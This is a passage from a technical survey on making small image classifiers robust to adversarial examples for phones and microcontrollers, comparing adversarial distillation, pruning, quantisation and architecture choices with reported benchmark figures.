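Measurements of ordinary models can fill part of the gap. *MobileAgeNet* (2026), a 12.34 MB network that estimates age from a face, takes 14.4 milliseconds per image on a Motorola Edge 40. *On-Device Vision Training, Deployment, and Inference on a Thumb-Sized Microcontroller* (2026) describes a network with 20,595 parameters that needs 159 milliseconds per image and about 235 KB of memory.

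Doubling the number of filters in every layer of an ordinary convolutional network roughly quadruples the computation. If running time grew in proportion, the phone model would take about 58 milliseconds, well above the 30 milliseconds that *MobileAgeNet* treats as the usual limit for interactive use. The microcontroller would process fewer than two images a second instead of about six.

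## Can a large robust model train a small one?

Adversarial distillation trains a small network, the student, on adversarially altered images to match the outputs of a large robust network, the teacher. A suitable teacher raises MobileNetV2's robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 by three to six points over adversarial training alone, but an unsuitable one can leave a student less robust than it would have been without a teacher. Only the developer needs the teacher, so the model on the phone is no larger or slower.

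### Soft labels and the search for altered images

An ordinary label gives all the probability to one class, while a teacher's output, called a soft label, spreads it across several. The soft label for a blurry picture of a cat might be 70% cat, 20% dog and 10% everything else. These probabilities show which classes look alike and how certain the answer can be.

The soft labels have to come from a robust network. *Revisiting Adversarial Robustness Distillation* (2021) reports that a student's robustness dropped drastically when the soft labels came from a conventionally trained teacher or from mixing some uncertainty into the true labels. In *Adversarially Robust Distillation*, Goldblum, Fowl and colleagues (2019) found that students can acquire much of a robust teacher's robustness even from clean images. Their method, ARD, adds altered images to make the student more robust.

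A round of adversarial distillation runs as follows.

1. Take a batch of training images and keep the teacher's weights fixed.
2. Search the perturbation set of each image for a harmful alteration, in small steps as in PGD training.
3. Run the altered images through the student, and the clean or altered images through the teacher.
4. Update the student's weights to bring its outputs closer to the teacher's.

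Methods differ in what the search is meant to increase and in which teacher output is the target. *Sample-wise Adaptive Weighting for Transfer Consistency in Adversarial Distillation* (Lee and Chung, 2025) compares the main ones. In the table, S and T are the student's and teacher's outputs, x is the clean image, x′ is the altered image, y is the true label and L is the cross-entropy loss. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, as in TRADES.

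| Method | The search increases | Training decreases |
|---|---|---|
| ARD | L(S(x′), y) | KL(T(x) ‖ S(x′)) |
| RSLAD | KL(T(x) ‖ S(x′)) | KL(T(x) ‖ S(x′)) |
| AdaAD | KL(T(x′) ‖ S(x′)) | KL(T(x′) ‖ S(x′)) |

Each method can also include a term for the student's output on the clean image.

ARD searches for altered images the same way PGD training does, using the student and the true label. RSLAD, the method from *Revisiting Adversarial Robustness Distillation*, searches for the altered image on which the student's output differs most from the teacher's output on the clean image. AdaAD runs the altered image through both networks and searches for the one on which their outputs differ most. If an alteration lowers the teacher's confidence in "cat" from 90% to 60%, the student's target is 90% under ARD and RSLAD but 60% under AdaAD.

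Involving the teacher in the search seems to help AdaAD. *Indirect Gradient Matching for Adversarial Robust Distillation* (2023) reports a significant drop in robustness when PGD on the student alone replaced AdaAD's search. But AdaAD must compute gradients through the large network at every step, which makes it slow. On one graphics card, Lee and Chung measured 17.8 passes through CIFAR-10 per hour with ARD, 10.9 with RSLAD and 1.2 with AdaAD. At those speeds, their 200-pass training takes 11 hours, 18 hours and almost a week, respectively.

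### What a phone-sized student gains

Li and colleagues distilled a WideResNet-34-10 into MobileNetV2 and ResNet-18. The teacher's accuracy under AutoAttack was 54.33% on CIFAR-10 and 29.19% on CIFAR-100. The table gives the students' results. IAD relies less on the teacher where its guidance looks unreliable, PeerAiD trains a tutor network alongside the student, and CGARD is Li and colleagues' own method.

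| Method | MobileNetV2, CIFAR-10, clean | MobileNetV2, CIFAR-10, robust | ResNet-18, CIFAR-10, robust | MobileNetV2, CIFAR-100, robust | ResNet-18, CIFAR-100, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARD | 81.80% | 48.67% | 50.01% | 26.02% | 26.42% |
| IAD | 81.44% | 48.06% | 50.10% | 26.36% | 26.80% |
| PeerAiD | 82.12% | 48.76% | 50.25% | 26.92% | 27.97% |
| AdaAD | 83.86% | 49.95% | 52.02% | 25.55% | 27.80% |
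| RSLAD | 83.11% | 50.28% | 51.49% | 26.94% | 28.00% |
| CGARD | 82.19% | 50.86% | 52.46% | 27.66% | 28.49% |

With PGD training and no teacher, MobileNetV2 scored 45.11% on CIFAR-10, 9.2 points below the teacher. RSLAD closes 56% of that gap and CGARD 62%. These figures slightly overstate the benefit of distillation, because the teacher was trained with squeeze training, which works better than plain PGD training. MobileNetV2 reaches 47.12% with squeeze training alone, and from that baseline RSLAD closes 44% of the gap and CGARD 52%. On CIFAR-100, CGARD closes about two thirds of the gap, measured the same way.

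Clean accuracy rises too. PGD training had cost MobileNetV2 11.8 points on CIFAR-10, of which CGARD restores 2.2 and AdaAD 3.9.

CGARD searches for two altered images at once, both within the perturbation set. One is the usual harmful image for the student. The other, the favourable image, must leave the teacher at least as confident in the correct class as the clean image does. The search maximises the difference between the student's output on the harmful image and the teacher's output on the favourable one. Training then moves the student's output on the harmful image towards the teacher's outputs on both images. With only one of these two targets, ResNet-18 scored about 51.8% instead of 52.46%.

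Improvements this small may be chance, and Li and colleagues don't report repeated runs. Lee and Chung trained each of their students three times. For MobileNetV2, the standard deviation of AutoAttack accuracy was mostly below 0.25 points, but it reached 0.60 for RSLAD with one teacher. CGARD leads the next-best method by 0.44 to 0.72 points in the four comparisons. Its lead in all four is some evidence that it is better, but a developer who chose the simpler RSLAD would lose very little accuracy. The gain from distillation itself, at least three points for MobileNetV2 with either method on CIFAR-10, is far too large to be chance.

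In *CARD* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026), the same group used the finished student's outputs to help retrain the teacher, which then trained the student again. The extra round made students more robust in most of the settings the group tested, and they generally kept their clean accuracy.

Distillation can also fail to help. *DARD* (Zou, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports 46.63% for a ResNet-18 after plain adversarial training, 45.78% after ARD and 47.75% after its own method. The teacher was a ResNet-56, which in its usual CIFAR version has fewer than a million parameters, so the "large" network was probably much smaller than the student.

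### Why a better teacher can produce a worse student

A teacher with 54.33% robust accuracy is weak by current standards, so an obvious way to improve the student is to use a stronger teacher. Lee and Chung tried 15 teachers from RobustBench on the same ResNet-18 student. The table shows seven of them, all used with RSLAD. For comparison, TRADES without a teacher gave 46.46%.

| Teacher | Teacher's robust accuracy | Student's robust accuracy | Transferable images |
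|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-94-16 | 73.71% | 44.07% | 20% |
| WideResNet-82-8 | 71.59% | 47.59% | 38% |
| WideResNet-70-16 | 64.20% | 50.94% | 68% |
| WideResNet-28-10 | 63.38% | 41.08% | 15% |
| PreActResNet-18 | 58.50% | 46.61% | 42% |
| WideResNet-34-10 | 56.94% | 52.21% | 98% |
| ResNet-18 | 55.54% | 45.33% | 37% |

The most robust teacher produced one of the worst students, and a teacher almost 17 points weaker produced the best.

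The older explanation is a capacity gap, meaning that the large teacher's function is too complicated for a small network to imitate. *Revisiting Adversarial Robustness Distillation* found that students improve as the teacher grows, but only until the teacher is moderately large, and called this robust saturation.

Size alone doesn't explain Lee and Chung's results. Four of the teachers they tested shared the WideResNet-28-10 design, but their students ranged from 41.08% to 49.56%. The two 18-layer teachers, about as large as the student, did no better than TRADES.

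They blame overconfidence instead. The ineffective teachers gave nearly all the probability to the correct class, even on images altered to fool the student. A soft label like that is almost the same as an ordinary label, so the student loses most of the benefit of having a teacher. The scores are consistent with this. Over three runs, RSLAD with the WideResNet-28-10 teacher averaged 40.57%, compared with 40.85% for PGD training with no teacher.

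Lee and Chung connect confidence to overfitting through adversarial variance, their measure of how much a student depends on the particular images it trained on. They trained students on separate halves of CIFAR-10, attacked them on the same test images and compared their outputs. The variance was 0.006 with the WideResNet-34-10 teacher and 0.306 with the WideResNet-28-10. The WideResNet-34-10's student lost 0.15 points of accuracy under PGD between its best point and the end of training, while the WideResNet-28-10's student lost 7.01.

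Lee and Chung provide the best evidence that confidence causes the problem. They used a single teacher, the WideResNet-70-16, and mixed increasing amounts of the true label into its outputs, which made it more confident and changed nothing else. The variance rose with every increase.

The last column of the table concerns transferable images. Lee and Chung altered each training image in the way that most harmed the student, then gave the altered image to the teacher. They call an image transferable if the teacher's output on this version is closer to its output under the alteration that most harms the teacher than to its output on the clean image. Students were generally more robust when their teachers had more transferable images.

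The evidence that transferability itself matters is weaker. Using the 73.71% teacher, Lee and Chung trained a student on all the images for 90 passes, then continued on either the 4,839 transferable images or the other 45,161. Robust accuracy was 44.00% with the transferable images and 43.05% with the others. The transferable images did as well as the rest despite being only about a tenth of the data, but a one-point difference is weak evidence. Teachers also tend to be less confident on transferable images, so the effect may come from confidence alone.

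Early stopping would prevent some of the damage. Lee and Chung's scores appear to come from the end of training, since their PGD-trained ResNet-18 reached only 40.85%, compared with 48.04% in Li and colleagues' study. The student of the 73.71% teacher averaged 47.17% under a 20-step PGD attack, 5.44 points below its peak, so stopping at the peak would have given about 52.6%. A student of a larger network from the same source as the 56.94% teacher scored 54.68% under the same attack. With early stopping, the strongest teacher would still be the worse choice, but by about two points instead of seven or eight.

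### How the student's capacity comes back in

A follow-up, *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* (Lee and Chung, 2026), describes another way capacity matters. Lee and Chung trained 60 networks of each of four designs, using six training methods with ten random seeds each, and counted the CIFAR-10 training images that all 60 networks of a design misclassified even at their most robust point. There were 8,979 such images for MobileNetV2 (18% of the training set), 5,217 for ResNet-18, and 1,559 for WideResNet-34-10.

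The theory concerns a two-layer student that can't represent one of the features needed for robust classification. Some images can be recognised only by that feature. If the teacher is confident about those images, the student can match it only by memorising the random noise in each one, and this noise eventually outweighs what the student has properly learned. If the teacher is uncertain about them, the student can match it with little memorisation.

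On this view, a student's robustness depends on how confident the teacher is about images beyond the student's ability, whatever the teacher's size. A developer could check that confidence before training any students, and Lee and Chung found that a teacher's uncertainty on these images predicted the student's robustness well. The theory explains the failure of the 18-layer teachers less well, because a ResNet-18 student should be able to represent most features that a ResNet-18 teacher uses.

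### Giving confident targets less weight

Lee and Chung's remedy, SAAD, weights each training image by the entropy of the teacher's output on the altered version. Entropy measures how spread out the probabilities are:

H(p) = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ

With ten classes, if the teacher gives one class a probability of 99% and divides the rest evenly among the others, the entropy is 0.08. If it gives that class only 60%, the entropy is 1.55, so the image counts about 20 times as much in training. A variant, SAAD-C, restores clean accuracy by also training the student to match the teacher on clean images, mainly those where the teacher is confident.

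The table shows MobileNetV2's results on CIFAR-10 with two of the ineffective teachers, as averages over three runs with standard deviations for robust accuracy.

| Training | Clean, 73.71% teacher | Robust, 73.71% teacher | Clean, 63.38% teacher | Robust, 63.38% teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RSLAD | 83.22% | 42.56% ± 0.60 | 83.41% | 41.78% ± 0.16 |
| AdaAD | 84.42% | 43.01% ± 0.11 | 84.37% | 41.95% ± 0.49 |
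| SAAD | 82.04% | 49.88% ± 0.16 | 80.60% | 48.29% ± 0.10 |
| SAAD-C | 85.16% | 49.34% ± 0.09 | 84.81% | 48.08% ± 0.23 |

Compared with TRADES without a teacher, which gave 46.50%, RSLAD and AdaAD made the student worse and SAAD made it better. These differences are many times larger than the variation between runs.

The weighting explains only part of SAAD's lead, though. SAAD also averages the student's weights over the later part of training, which reduces overfitting, while the other methods in the table don't. When Lee and Chung added averaging to two of those methods, on ResNet-18 with the 63.38% teacher, RSLAD rose from 40.57% to 46.60% and IGDM, the method SAAD builds on, rose from 44.76% to 48.18%. SAAD scored 50.35%. More than half of its lead over IGDM therefore came from averaging, and the rest, about two points, came from its other changes.

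Even with SAAD, a teacher with 73.71% robust accuracy brought MobileNetV2 to 49.88%, slightly less than the 50.28% that Li and colleagues obtained with plain RSLAD and a 54.33% teacher. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different training settings, but a teacher 19 points more robust brought no visible benefit. With an effective teacher, SAAD hardly improved on IGDM (52.69% against 52.55% for ResNet-18). Choosing the right teacher is at least as useful as choosing the latest method. SAAD is most useful when a developer has only one teacher and can't tell how well it will work.

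### One training run for many devices

A developer who supports many kinds of device may want a different student for each. *ProARD* (Mousavi, Mousavi and Daneshtalab, 2025) trains one large network that contains more than 10¹⁹ smaller ones, all sharing its weights. It first trains the full network with TRADES, then uses RSLAD's loss to train smaller networks drawn from it, with the full network as their teacher.

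ProARD trains MobileNet-type networks in stages, first varying only the size of the filters, then also the number of layers, and finally also the width inside each block. Drawing networks of all shapes at random from the start worked much worse. To find a network for a given device, ProARD measures 2,000 of the smaller networks, trains a simple model to predict the accuracy and robustness of the others, and searches for the best one within the device's computing limit.

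On CIFAR-10, the chosen MobileNetV3-type network had 50.9% accuracy under a 20-step PGD attack, compared with 50.5% for a MobileNetV3 distilled separately with RSLAD. On CIFAR-100 it was slightly behind, at 27.8% against 28.7%. Mousavi and colleagues didn't run AutoAttack, so all these figures may be a few points too high.

ProARD reportedly cut the total compute needed to train models for 50 devices by a factor of 60. Taken literally, this means the whole procedure takes less compute than one RSLAD run. That is hard to believe of a method that makes 660 passes through the data, unless the comparison counts training a separate large teacher for every RSLAD run. A developer would need to train that teacher only once. The saving should still be large for anyone supporting dozens of devices.

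### A second teacher for clean images

*CIARD* (2025) uses two teachers, a conventionally trained one for clean images and a robust one for altered images. Its loss also pushes the student away from the conventional teacher's output wherever an alteration has fooled that teacher. After 50 of the 300 passes, the robust teacher also starts training on the new altered images so that it keeps up with the attacks.

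The CIARD method gave MobileNetV2 89.51% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10, about six points more than RSLAD in the same study, but its accuracy under PGD was 47.67%, compared with 53.25% for RSLAD. *CIARD* ranks methods by the average of clean and robust accuracy, which hides this loss of robustness. The CIARD student did better than RSLAD's against a gradient-free attack limited to 100 queries, but an attacker with the weights has no such limit, so RSLAD's student is safer if the model is copied.

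### Distillation compared with more training data

Extra data has raised robustness more than distillation has. The best ResNet-18 student in Lee and Chung's study reached 53.45%. Gowal and colleagues' PreActResNet-18, a similar network of the same size, reached 58.50% with 100 million generated images and no teacher. Training it required 2,000 times as many different images as CIFAR-10 provides, and a correspondingly long run.

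That PreActResNet-18 was one of Lee and Chung's teachers. Its ResNet-18 students, trained only on the original images, scored between 43.62% and 50.46% depending on the method. A network of that size can reach 58.50% robust accuracy, so limited capacity doesn't explain the students' lower scores. Soft labels on 50,000 images didn't make up for the millions of images the teacher had trained on.

A developer can combine a good teacher with generated data, because a teacher can label a generated image as easily as a real one. But the students in Li and colleagues' study and in Lee and Chung's were trained only on the original images, so we don't yet know how much MobileNetV2 would gain from the combination.

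## Does robustness survive pruning, quantisation and mobile architectures?

Pruning removes weights from a network, and quantisation stores the remaining ones with fewer bits. Removing nine tenths of an adversarially trained network's weights usually lowers its robust accuracy by only two to four points, provided the developer takes attacks into account when choosing which weights to remove. Rounding to 8 bits probably lowers robust accuracy by less than a point, but the evidence for that is weaker.

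### Why small weights can matter

The simplest pruning rule deletes the weights closest to zero, assuming they contribute least. Suppose a linear classifier has weights 2 and 0.2, and the input (0.25, 1) has class +1. The clean margin is 0.5 + 0.2 = 0.7. If an attacker can change each input value by up to ε = 0.3, the worst-case margin is 0.7 − 0.3 × 2.2 = 0.04, so the classifier still gives the correct answer.

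The rule deletes the weight of 0.2. The clean margin is still a comfortable 0.5, but the worst-case margin drops to 0.5 − 0.6 = −0.1. Deleting the larger weight would have left a worst-case margin of 0.2 − 0.06 = 0.14. The attacker can push the larger weight's input of 0.25 below zero, but not the smaller weight's input of 1.

Tests on clean images can miss most of the damage from pruning. In *HYDRA*, Sehwag, Wang and colleagues (2020) removed the smallest 99% of weights from VGG-16, an older 16-layer image network, and retrained the rest. With ordinary training, accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 95.1% to 86.1%. With adversarial training, robust accuracy fell from 51.9% to 34.1%, a loss of about a third.

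### Learning which connections to keep

HYDRA chooses the weights to keep by minimising the loss under attack.

1. Train the full network adversarially.
2. Freeze the weights and give each one an importance score, which starts out proportional to the weight itself.
3. Run attacked images through the network using only the top-scoring weights (1% of them, if the goal is to remove 99%). Adjust all the scores to lower the loss, so that an excluded weight can return.
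4. After 20 passes through the data, delete every weight outside the top group.
5. Train the surviving weights adversarially for another 100 passes.

HYDRA's search takes about 10% more computation than smallest-weight pruning. Its results depend heavily on the starting scores. When these were random, HYDRA did worse than smallest-weight pruning at 90% and 95% sparsity (the share of weights removed).

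The table shows VGG-16's clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 and its robust accuracy under a 50-step PGD attack with ten restarts. The last column is for networks trained with the reduced number of connections from the start.

| Sparsity | Weights left | HYDRA | Smallest weights removed | Sparse from the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 15.3 million | 82.7% / 51.9% | | |
| 90% | 1.5 million | 80.5% / 49.5% | 78.8% / 47.7% | 74.7% / 45.6% |
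| 95% | 0.77 million | 78.9% / 48.7% | 76.7% / 45.2% | 71.5% / 42.3% |
| 99% | 0.15 million | 73.2% / 41.7% | 63.2% / 34.1% | 34.4% / 24.6% |

AutoAttack lowered the full network's score to 48.3% and the 95% sparse network's to 44.8%. The gap between them hardly changed, so pruning had not simply masked the gradients.

Choosing which connections to keep can produce robustness by itself. Sehwag and colleagues started with a normally trained VGG-16 that had 0% robust accuracy and searched for the best half of its weights to keep, without changing their values. The pruned network reached 43.5% accuracy under PGD.

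HYDRA's entry on RobustBench is a pruned WideResNet-28-10 with 88.98% clean and 57.14% robust accuracy. An unpruned WideResNet-28-10, from the paper whose training recipe HYDRA borrowed, has 89.69% and 59.53%. The leaderboard doesn't give the pruned network's sparsity. The HYDRA paper (Sehwag et al.) reports that this design lost 0.3 points of accuracy under PGD attack at 90% sparsity, while a narrower WideResNet lost two points, so networks with more spare capacity tolerate pruning better.

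### Rewiring during training

Kundu, Nazemi and colleagues (2020), in *A Tunable Robust Pruning Framework Through Dynamic Network Rewiring of DNNs*, prune a network during a single training run. The network has few active weights from the start. After each pass through the data, the method deletes the smallest active weights in each layer and activates the same total number elsewhere, favouring places where recent gradients were largest. The share of active weights it replaces starts at half and shrinks steadily.

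Kundu and colleagues pruned a ResNet-18 to about one weight in 22. On RobustBench it has 87.32% clean accuracy and 40.41% robust accuracy, the latter almost 17 points below the HYDRA entry. The gap is weak evidence about the two pruning methods because the networks were trained differently. HYDRA's started with three times as many weights and trained on 500,000 extra images, while Kundu and colleagues gave clean images half the weight in their loss and kept the version with the best clean accuracy. They reported 47.35% robust accuracy, measured with a seven-step PGD attack.

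Piras, Pintor and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Pruning*, compared ten methods more fairly by rerunning them on the same networks, without extra data, and testing them with AutoAttack. They left out Kundu and colleagues' method but included FlyingBird, which also deletes and regrows weights during training. The table gives robust accuracy for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10.

| Method | 90% sparsity | 95% sparsity | 99% sparsity |
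|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest weights removed | 39.69% | 37.57% | 30.04% |
| The same, with LAMP | 42.19% | 39.94% | 36.98% |
| HYDRA | 43.34% | 42.45% | 38.80% |
| FlyingBird | 46.49% | 46.10% | 42.02% |
| HARP | 45.40% | 45.69% | 45.50% |

HYDRA removes the same share of weights from every layer. FlyingBird and HARP also learn how much to remove from each layer, and Piras and colleagues suspect that this is why they perform better. LAMP, a formula that takes little compute to set those shares, improved smallest-weight pruning by two to seven points and brought it close to HYDRA, which supports their explanation.

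HARP's flat scores are surprising, because the network at 99% sparsity has a tenth as many weights as the one at 90%. The scores may not stay flat on other tasks. On SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers, the score of HARP's ResNet-18 fell from 45.95% at 95% sparsity to 34.42% at 99%.

Older results in this field overstate robustness. Where the original papers had reported only PGD scores, the retest gave scores 1.7 to 6.4 points lower.

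### Pruning a large network or training a small one

If the developer measures size by stored weights, pruning a large network gives better robustness than training a small one. HARP's ResNet-18 at 99% sparsity keeps roughly 110,000 weights. In *Analysing robustness of tiny deep neural networks*, Mousavi, Zoljodi and Daneshtalab (2023) used TRADES to train MobileNet-tiny, a network for edge devices with 404,000 weights. It scored 39.91% on CIFAR-10 under a 20-step PGD attack, almost six points below the HARP network's score under the stronger AutoAttack.

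Removing whole channels can save more running time than removing individual weights. Zeroing individual weights leaves every layer at its full width, and ordinary chips take as long to multiply by zero as by any other number. Kundu and colleagues estimated that removing 95% of ResNet-18's weights individually would make it only 1.31 times faster. Removing whole channels made it 2.43 times faster, although that network kept almost four times as many weights. Both figures come from networks trained on clean images.

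Structured pruning, which removes whole filters or channels, reduces robustness more. Robust accuracy fell to 38.0% when HYDRA removed half of VGG-16's filters, and to 16.7% when it removed 90%. A later method, TwinRep, did much better in the retest by Piras and colleagues, reaching 44.30% with a ResNet-18 at 90% sparsity. If that figure is the share of weights removed, about 1.1 million weights remained. An unpruned MobileNet-tiny, widened to 1.09 million weights, scored 48.00% under PGD. Under AutoAttack, its accuracy would probably be about the same as the TwinRep model's.

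Pruning is the better choice for a device that can skip zeros, or where download size is the main constraint. For an ordinary phone chip, nobody has shown that pruning beats training a small network directly, and distillation from a good teacher can add several points to the small network's accuracy.

Pruning a network that is already compact works badly. MobileNetV2 had only 26.4% robust accuracy after HYDRA pruned it to 99% sparsity, and an earlier pruning method left it no better than chance. A narrow WideResNet that started with even fewer weights scored 34.1%, so the number of weights isn't the only cause.

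The large network may not need full training before pruning. In *Finding Dynamics Preserving Adversarial Winning Tickets*, Shi, Zheng and colleagues (2022) proved that an untrained network contains sparse subnetworks that adversarial training can make robust from scratch. They report that such subnetworks matched the full network. The retest didn't cover their method, but its results for three similar methods that choose connections this early were less encouraging. The best reached 37.08% at 99% sparsity, eight points behind HARP.

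### How rounding errors grow

Quantisation replaces each number r with an integer q. Thorsteinsson, Henriksen and colleagues (2024), in *An Empirical Study of the Influence of Adversarial Fine-Tuning*, give the usual formulas:

q = round(r / s) − z

s = (β − α) / (2^b − 1)

Here b is the number of bits, α and β are the ends of the range to cover, and z shifts the integers to line up with that range. The device approximates the original value as s(q + z).

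Suppose a layer's outputs lie between 0 and 6, with z = 0. With 8 bits, the step s is 6/255, or about 0.024, and an output of 1.30 rounds to 1.294. With 4 bits, the step is 0.4, and the same output rounds to 1.2.

Coarse rounding can erase an attacker's change or enlarge it. At 4 bits, 1.25 and 1.35 both round to 1.2, so a change of 0.10 disappears. But 1.38 rounds to 1.2 and 1.42 rounds to 1.6, so a change of 0.04 becomes 0.4, ten times larger. At 8 bits, the same 0.04 change becomes 0.024.

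A deeper network is more likely to enlarge a difference. If each layer multiplies the difference by 1.5, ten layers turn 0.01 into 0.58, which is more than a 4-bit step, so rounding can no longer erase it. If each layer multiplies it by 0.9, the difference shrinks to 0.0035 and rounding will usually remove it.

Lin, Gan and Han (2019) built a defence on this idea in *Defensive Quantization*. They added a penalty that keeps each layer's weight matrix close to orthogonal, so the layer neither stretches nor shrinks its input much. An ordinary wide ResNet's accuracy under attack fell from 39.3% at full precision to 30.2% at 5 bits and 19.0% at 4 bits, while its clean accuracy barely changed. With the strongest penalty, the 5-bit version reached 51.8% under attack, slightly more than its full-precision counterpart.

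The warning about very low precision has held up better than the defence. These scores come from the one-step FGSM attack on networks without adversarial training, and such networks score about 0% under PGD at this perturbation limit. Lin and colleagues did avoid the crudest form of gradient masking by ignoring the rounding when they computed gradients.

### Attacks on the integer model

The best recent test of 8-bit models uses brain signals instead of images. In *AERIAL*, Rehman and Shafique (2026) attacked EEGNet, a compact network that classifies which of four movements a person is imagining. They used 20-step PGD with five restarts and passed gradients straight through the rounding step.

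| Version of EEGNet | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|---|
| Full precision | 57.39% | 22.83% |
| 8 bits, rounded after training | 57.42% | 22.57% |
| 8 bits, retrained with rounding | 57.45% | 22.52% |
| Half the weights removed | 58.38% | 23.60% |
| 70% of the weights removed | 25.96% | 24.01% |

Eight-bit rounding neither helped nor hurt noticeably. Attacks built on the full-precision network worked almost as well on the rounded one, leaving it with 22.78% accuracy, so rounding gave no real protection against an attacker with either version. The last row has the highest score under attack only because that network had almost stopped classifying; guessing would be right 25% of the time.

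Rehman and Shafique also ran the quantised model on a Jetson Orin Nano. Its predictions matched those of the simulated version on 95% to 98% of clean and attacked inputs. The software fell back to full precision for some operations, so EEGNet ran half as fast at 8 bits as at full precision.

Quantisation can look like a defence when it is tested with weaker attacks. Huckelberry, Garavagno and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking TinyML*, attacked an 8-bit CIFAR-10 network from a standard microcontroller benchmark. The best attack based on the network's confidence scores lowered its accuracy from 85.3% to 65.6%. They then trained a substitute network on the target's outputs and used the substitute's gradients to create images that lowered the target's accuracy to 38.0%. An attacker who has the model file does not need to train a substitute.

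*Breaking the Limits of Quantization-Aware Defenses* (2025) reports that pixel-level attacks weaken at even lower precision, and attributes this partly to distorted gradients. Adversarial patches made on the 32-bit model still worked at 8, 4 and 2 bits.

None of these models had adversarial training, so their results don't show how much a robust network loses. The HYDRA experiments do include robust networks at 8 bits, and Sehwag and colleagues report a loss of less than half a point in clean and robust accuracy. The clean result is convincing, but they tested robustness only with transfer attacks and Square Attack. For the unpruned network, accuracy under Square Attack rose as precision fell, from 64.1% at 12 bits to 75.4% at 6 bits, which is a typical sign of masking.

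Their transfer scores stayed nearly level, between 60.8% and 62.1%, but the transfer attack must have been weak. A 12-bit network is almost the same function as the original, and PGD had reduced the original to 51.9%. A small loss of robustness at 8 bits is still the most likely outcome, because the rounding steps are so fine, but a developer should confirm it on the shipped file.

### Choosing a design for a fixed size

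In *RobArch*, Peng, Xu and colleagues (2023) trained more than 150 networks on ImageNet to see which parts of a design matter for robustness when the number of weights stays near 26 million. The table lists single changes to ResNet-50 and the resulting robust accuracy under ten-step PGD at ε = 4/255.

| Change | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 56.09% | 30.43% |
| Deeper and narrower | 57.35% | 33.33% |
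| SiLU in place of ReLU | 58.19% | 34.07% |
| Filters of 7 by 7 pixels | 59.70% | 34.67% |
| Convolutions split into two groups | 57.31% | 32.09% |

SiLU is a smooth curve that resembles ReLU without the corner at zero. In *Revisiting Residual Networks for Adversarial Robustness*, Huang, Lu and colleagues (2023) are more cautious about it. They trained over 1,200 networks on smaller images and found that smooth activation functions helped only with the right training settings.

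Both studies favour deeper networks. At equal computation, Huang and colleagues found that the best ratio of depth (blocks per stage) to width (the widening factor) was 7 to 3. The common WideResNet-28-10 has 4 blocks per stage and a widening factor of 10, so it is far too wide by this rule. One of their redesigned networks, with 147 million weights, scored 61.10% under AutoAttack, a percentage point higher than a WideResNet with 267 million. But when Peng and colleagues increased depth further, their fast one-step training failed because of catastrophic overfitting.

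These findings are awkward for mobile designs, which rely on depthwise-separable convolution. An ordinary 3-by-3 convolution from 64 channels to 64 needs 36,864 weights. The separable version needs about an eighth as many: 576 to filter each channel separately and 4,096 to mix the channels at each pixel. MobileNetV2 places the filtering step inside an inverted bottleneck, which increases the number of channels before filtering and reduces it afterwards.

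In the ImageNet experiments, splitting convolutions into two groups improved robustness, but the benefit faded with more groups, up to the fully depthwise case. Inverted bottlenecks lowered robustness and were never the best block at any size Huang and colleagues tried. The plain two-convolution block was best for their smaller networks, but even those had tens of millions of weights. On a phone, replacing convolutions that need little computation with ones that need more would mean making the network narrower or shallower elsewhere.

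Mobile blocks do reasonably well at a realistic size. Mousavi and colleagues took MobileNet-tiny, which consists of inverted bottlenecks, and widened either the middle of each block or the whole network.

| Weights | What they widened | Multiply-adds per image | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 million | nothing | 16 million | 69.23% | 39.91% |
| 0.52 million | middle of blocks | 24 million | 75.98% | 46.81% |
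| 1.09 million | middle of blocks | 59 million | 78.72% | 47.83% |
| 1.09 million | whole network | 45 million | 78.24% | 48.00% |
| 2.28 million | whole network | 91 million | 79.15% | 47.11% |

Adding 120,000 weights to the smallest network raised robust accuracy by almost seven points, but quadrupling the size after that added almost nothing. The two networks with 1.09 million weights were equally robust, so the developer may as well choose the one that needs less computation. These scores come from the end of training, when robust overfitting may have lowered the largest network's score.

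Robust architecture search automates such comparisons by scoring many candidate designs under attack. The distillation method ProARD ends with such a search, but the resulting phone-sized network for CIFAR-10 was hardly more robust than a standard MobileNetV3, so the search mainly saved training runs. A search could matter more below half a million weights, where the results for MobileNet-tiny change so steeply, but the original MobileNet-tiny came from a search that didn't include attacks.

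### The order of the steps

Whatever the developer prunes, the training afterwards has to be adversarial to keep the network robust. When Thorsteinsson and colleagues compressed robust networks and fine-tuned them on clean images, the networks recovered clean accuracy but lost much of their robustness. Fine-tuning on attacked images raised robust accuracy in every case they tried.

Fine-tuning a pruned network to copy the robust original's outputs isn't a full substitute for adversarial training. PwoA, one of the methods Piras and colleagues retested, fine-tunes this way. Starting from the same robust ResNet-18 as HARP, it matched HARP at 90% sparsity but reached only 28.95% at 99%, where HARP reached 45.50%. The fine-tuning may not explain the whole gap, because the two methods also remove different weights.

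To save compute, Thorsteinsson and colleagues propose compressing an ordinary network and making it robust only in a short adversarial fine-tuning stage at the end. They report results comparable to full adversarial training, but their full training runs lasted just 20 passes over the data, so the networks they compared against were probably undertrained. HARP and FlyingBird, the strongest methods in the retest, train adversarially throughout.

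The evidence therefore favours adversarial training first, then pruning guided by the loss under attack, then adversarial fine-tuning, and 8-bit rounding last. Retraining EEGNet with the rounding in place gained nothing over rounding it at the end. At 4 or 5 bits, where ordinary networks became much easier to fool, the developer would probably need to include the rounding in the adversarial fine-tuning. Some conversion tools fine-tune the rounded network on clean images to recover lost accuracy. For a robust network, the developer should use attacked images instead or skip the step.

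## How can a small network be trained so that its robustness can be proved?

A certificate is a proof that no change in the perturbation set alters a classifier's correct answer at a given input. It covers attacks that nobody has invented yet, whereas a failed attack doesn't prove robustness because a different attack might succeed.

Certified accuracy is the share of test inputs for which a verifier, a program that searches for proofs of robustness, finds one. A verifier can miss a proof that exists, so certified accuracy may be lower than the true robust accuracy but never higher. The true figure lies between certified accuracy and accuracy under attack, which can be too high but never too low.

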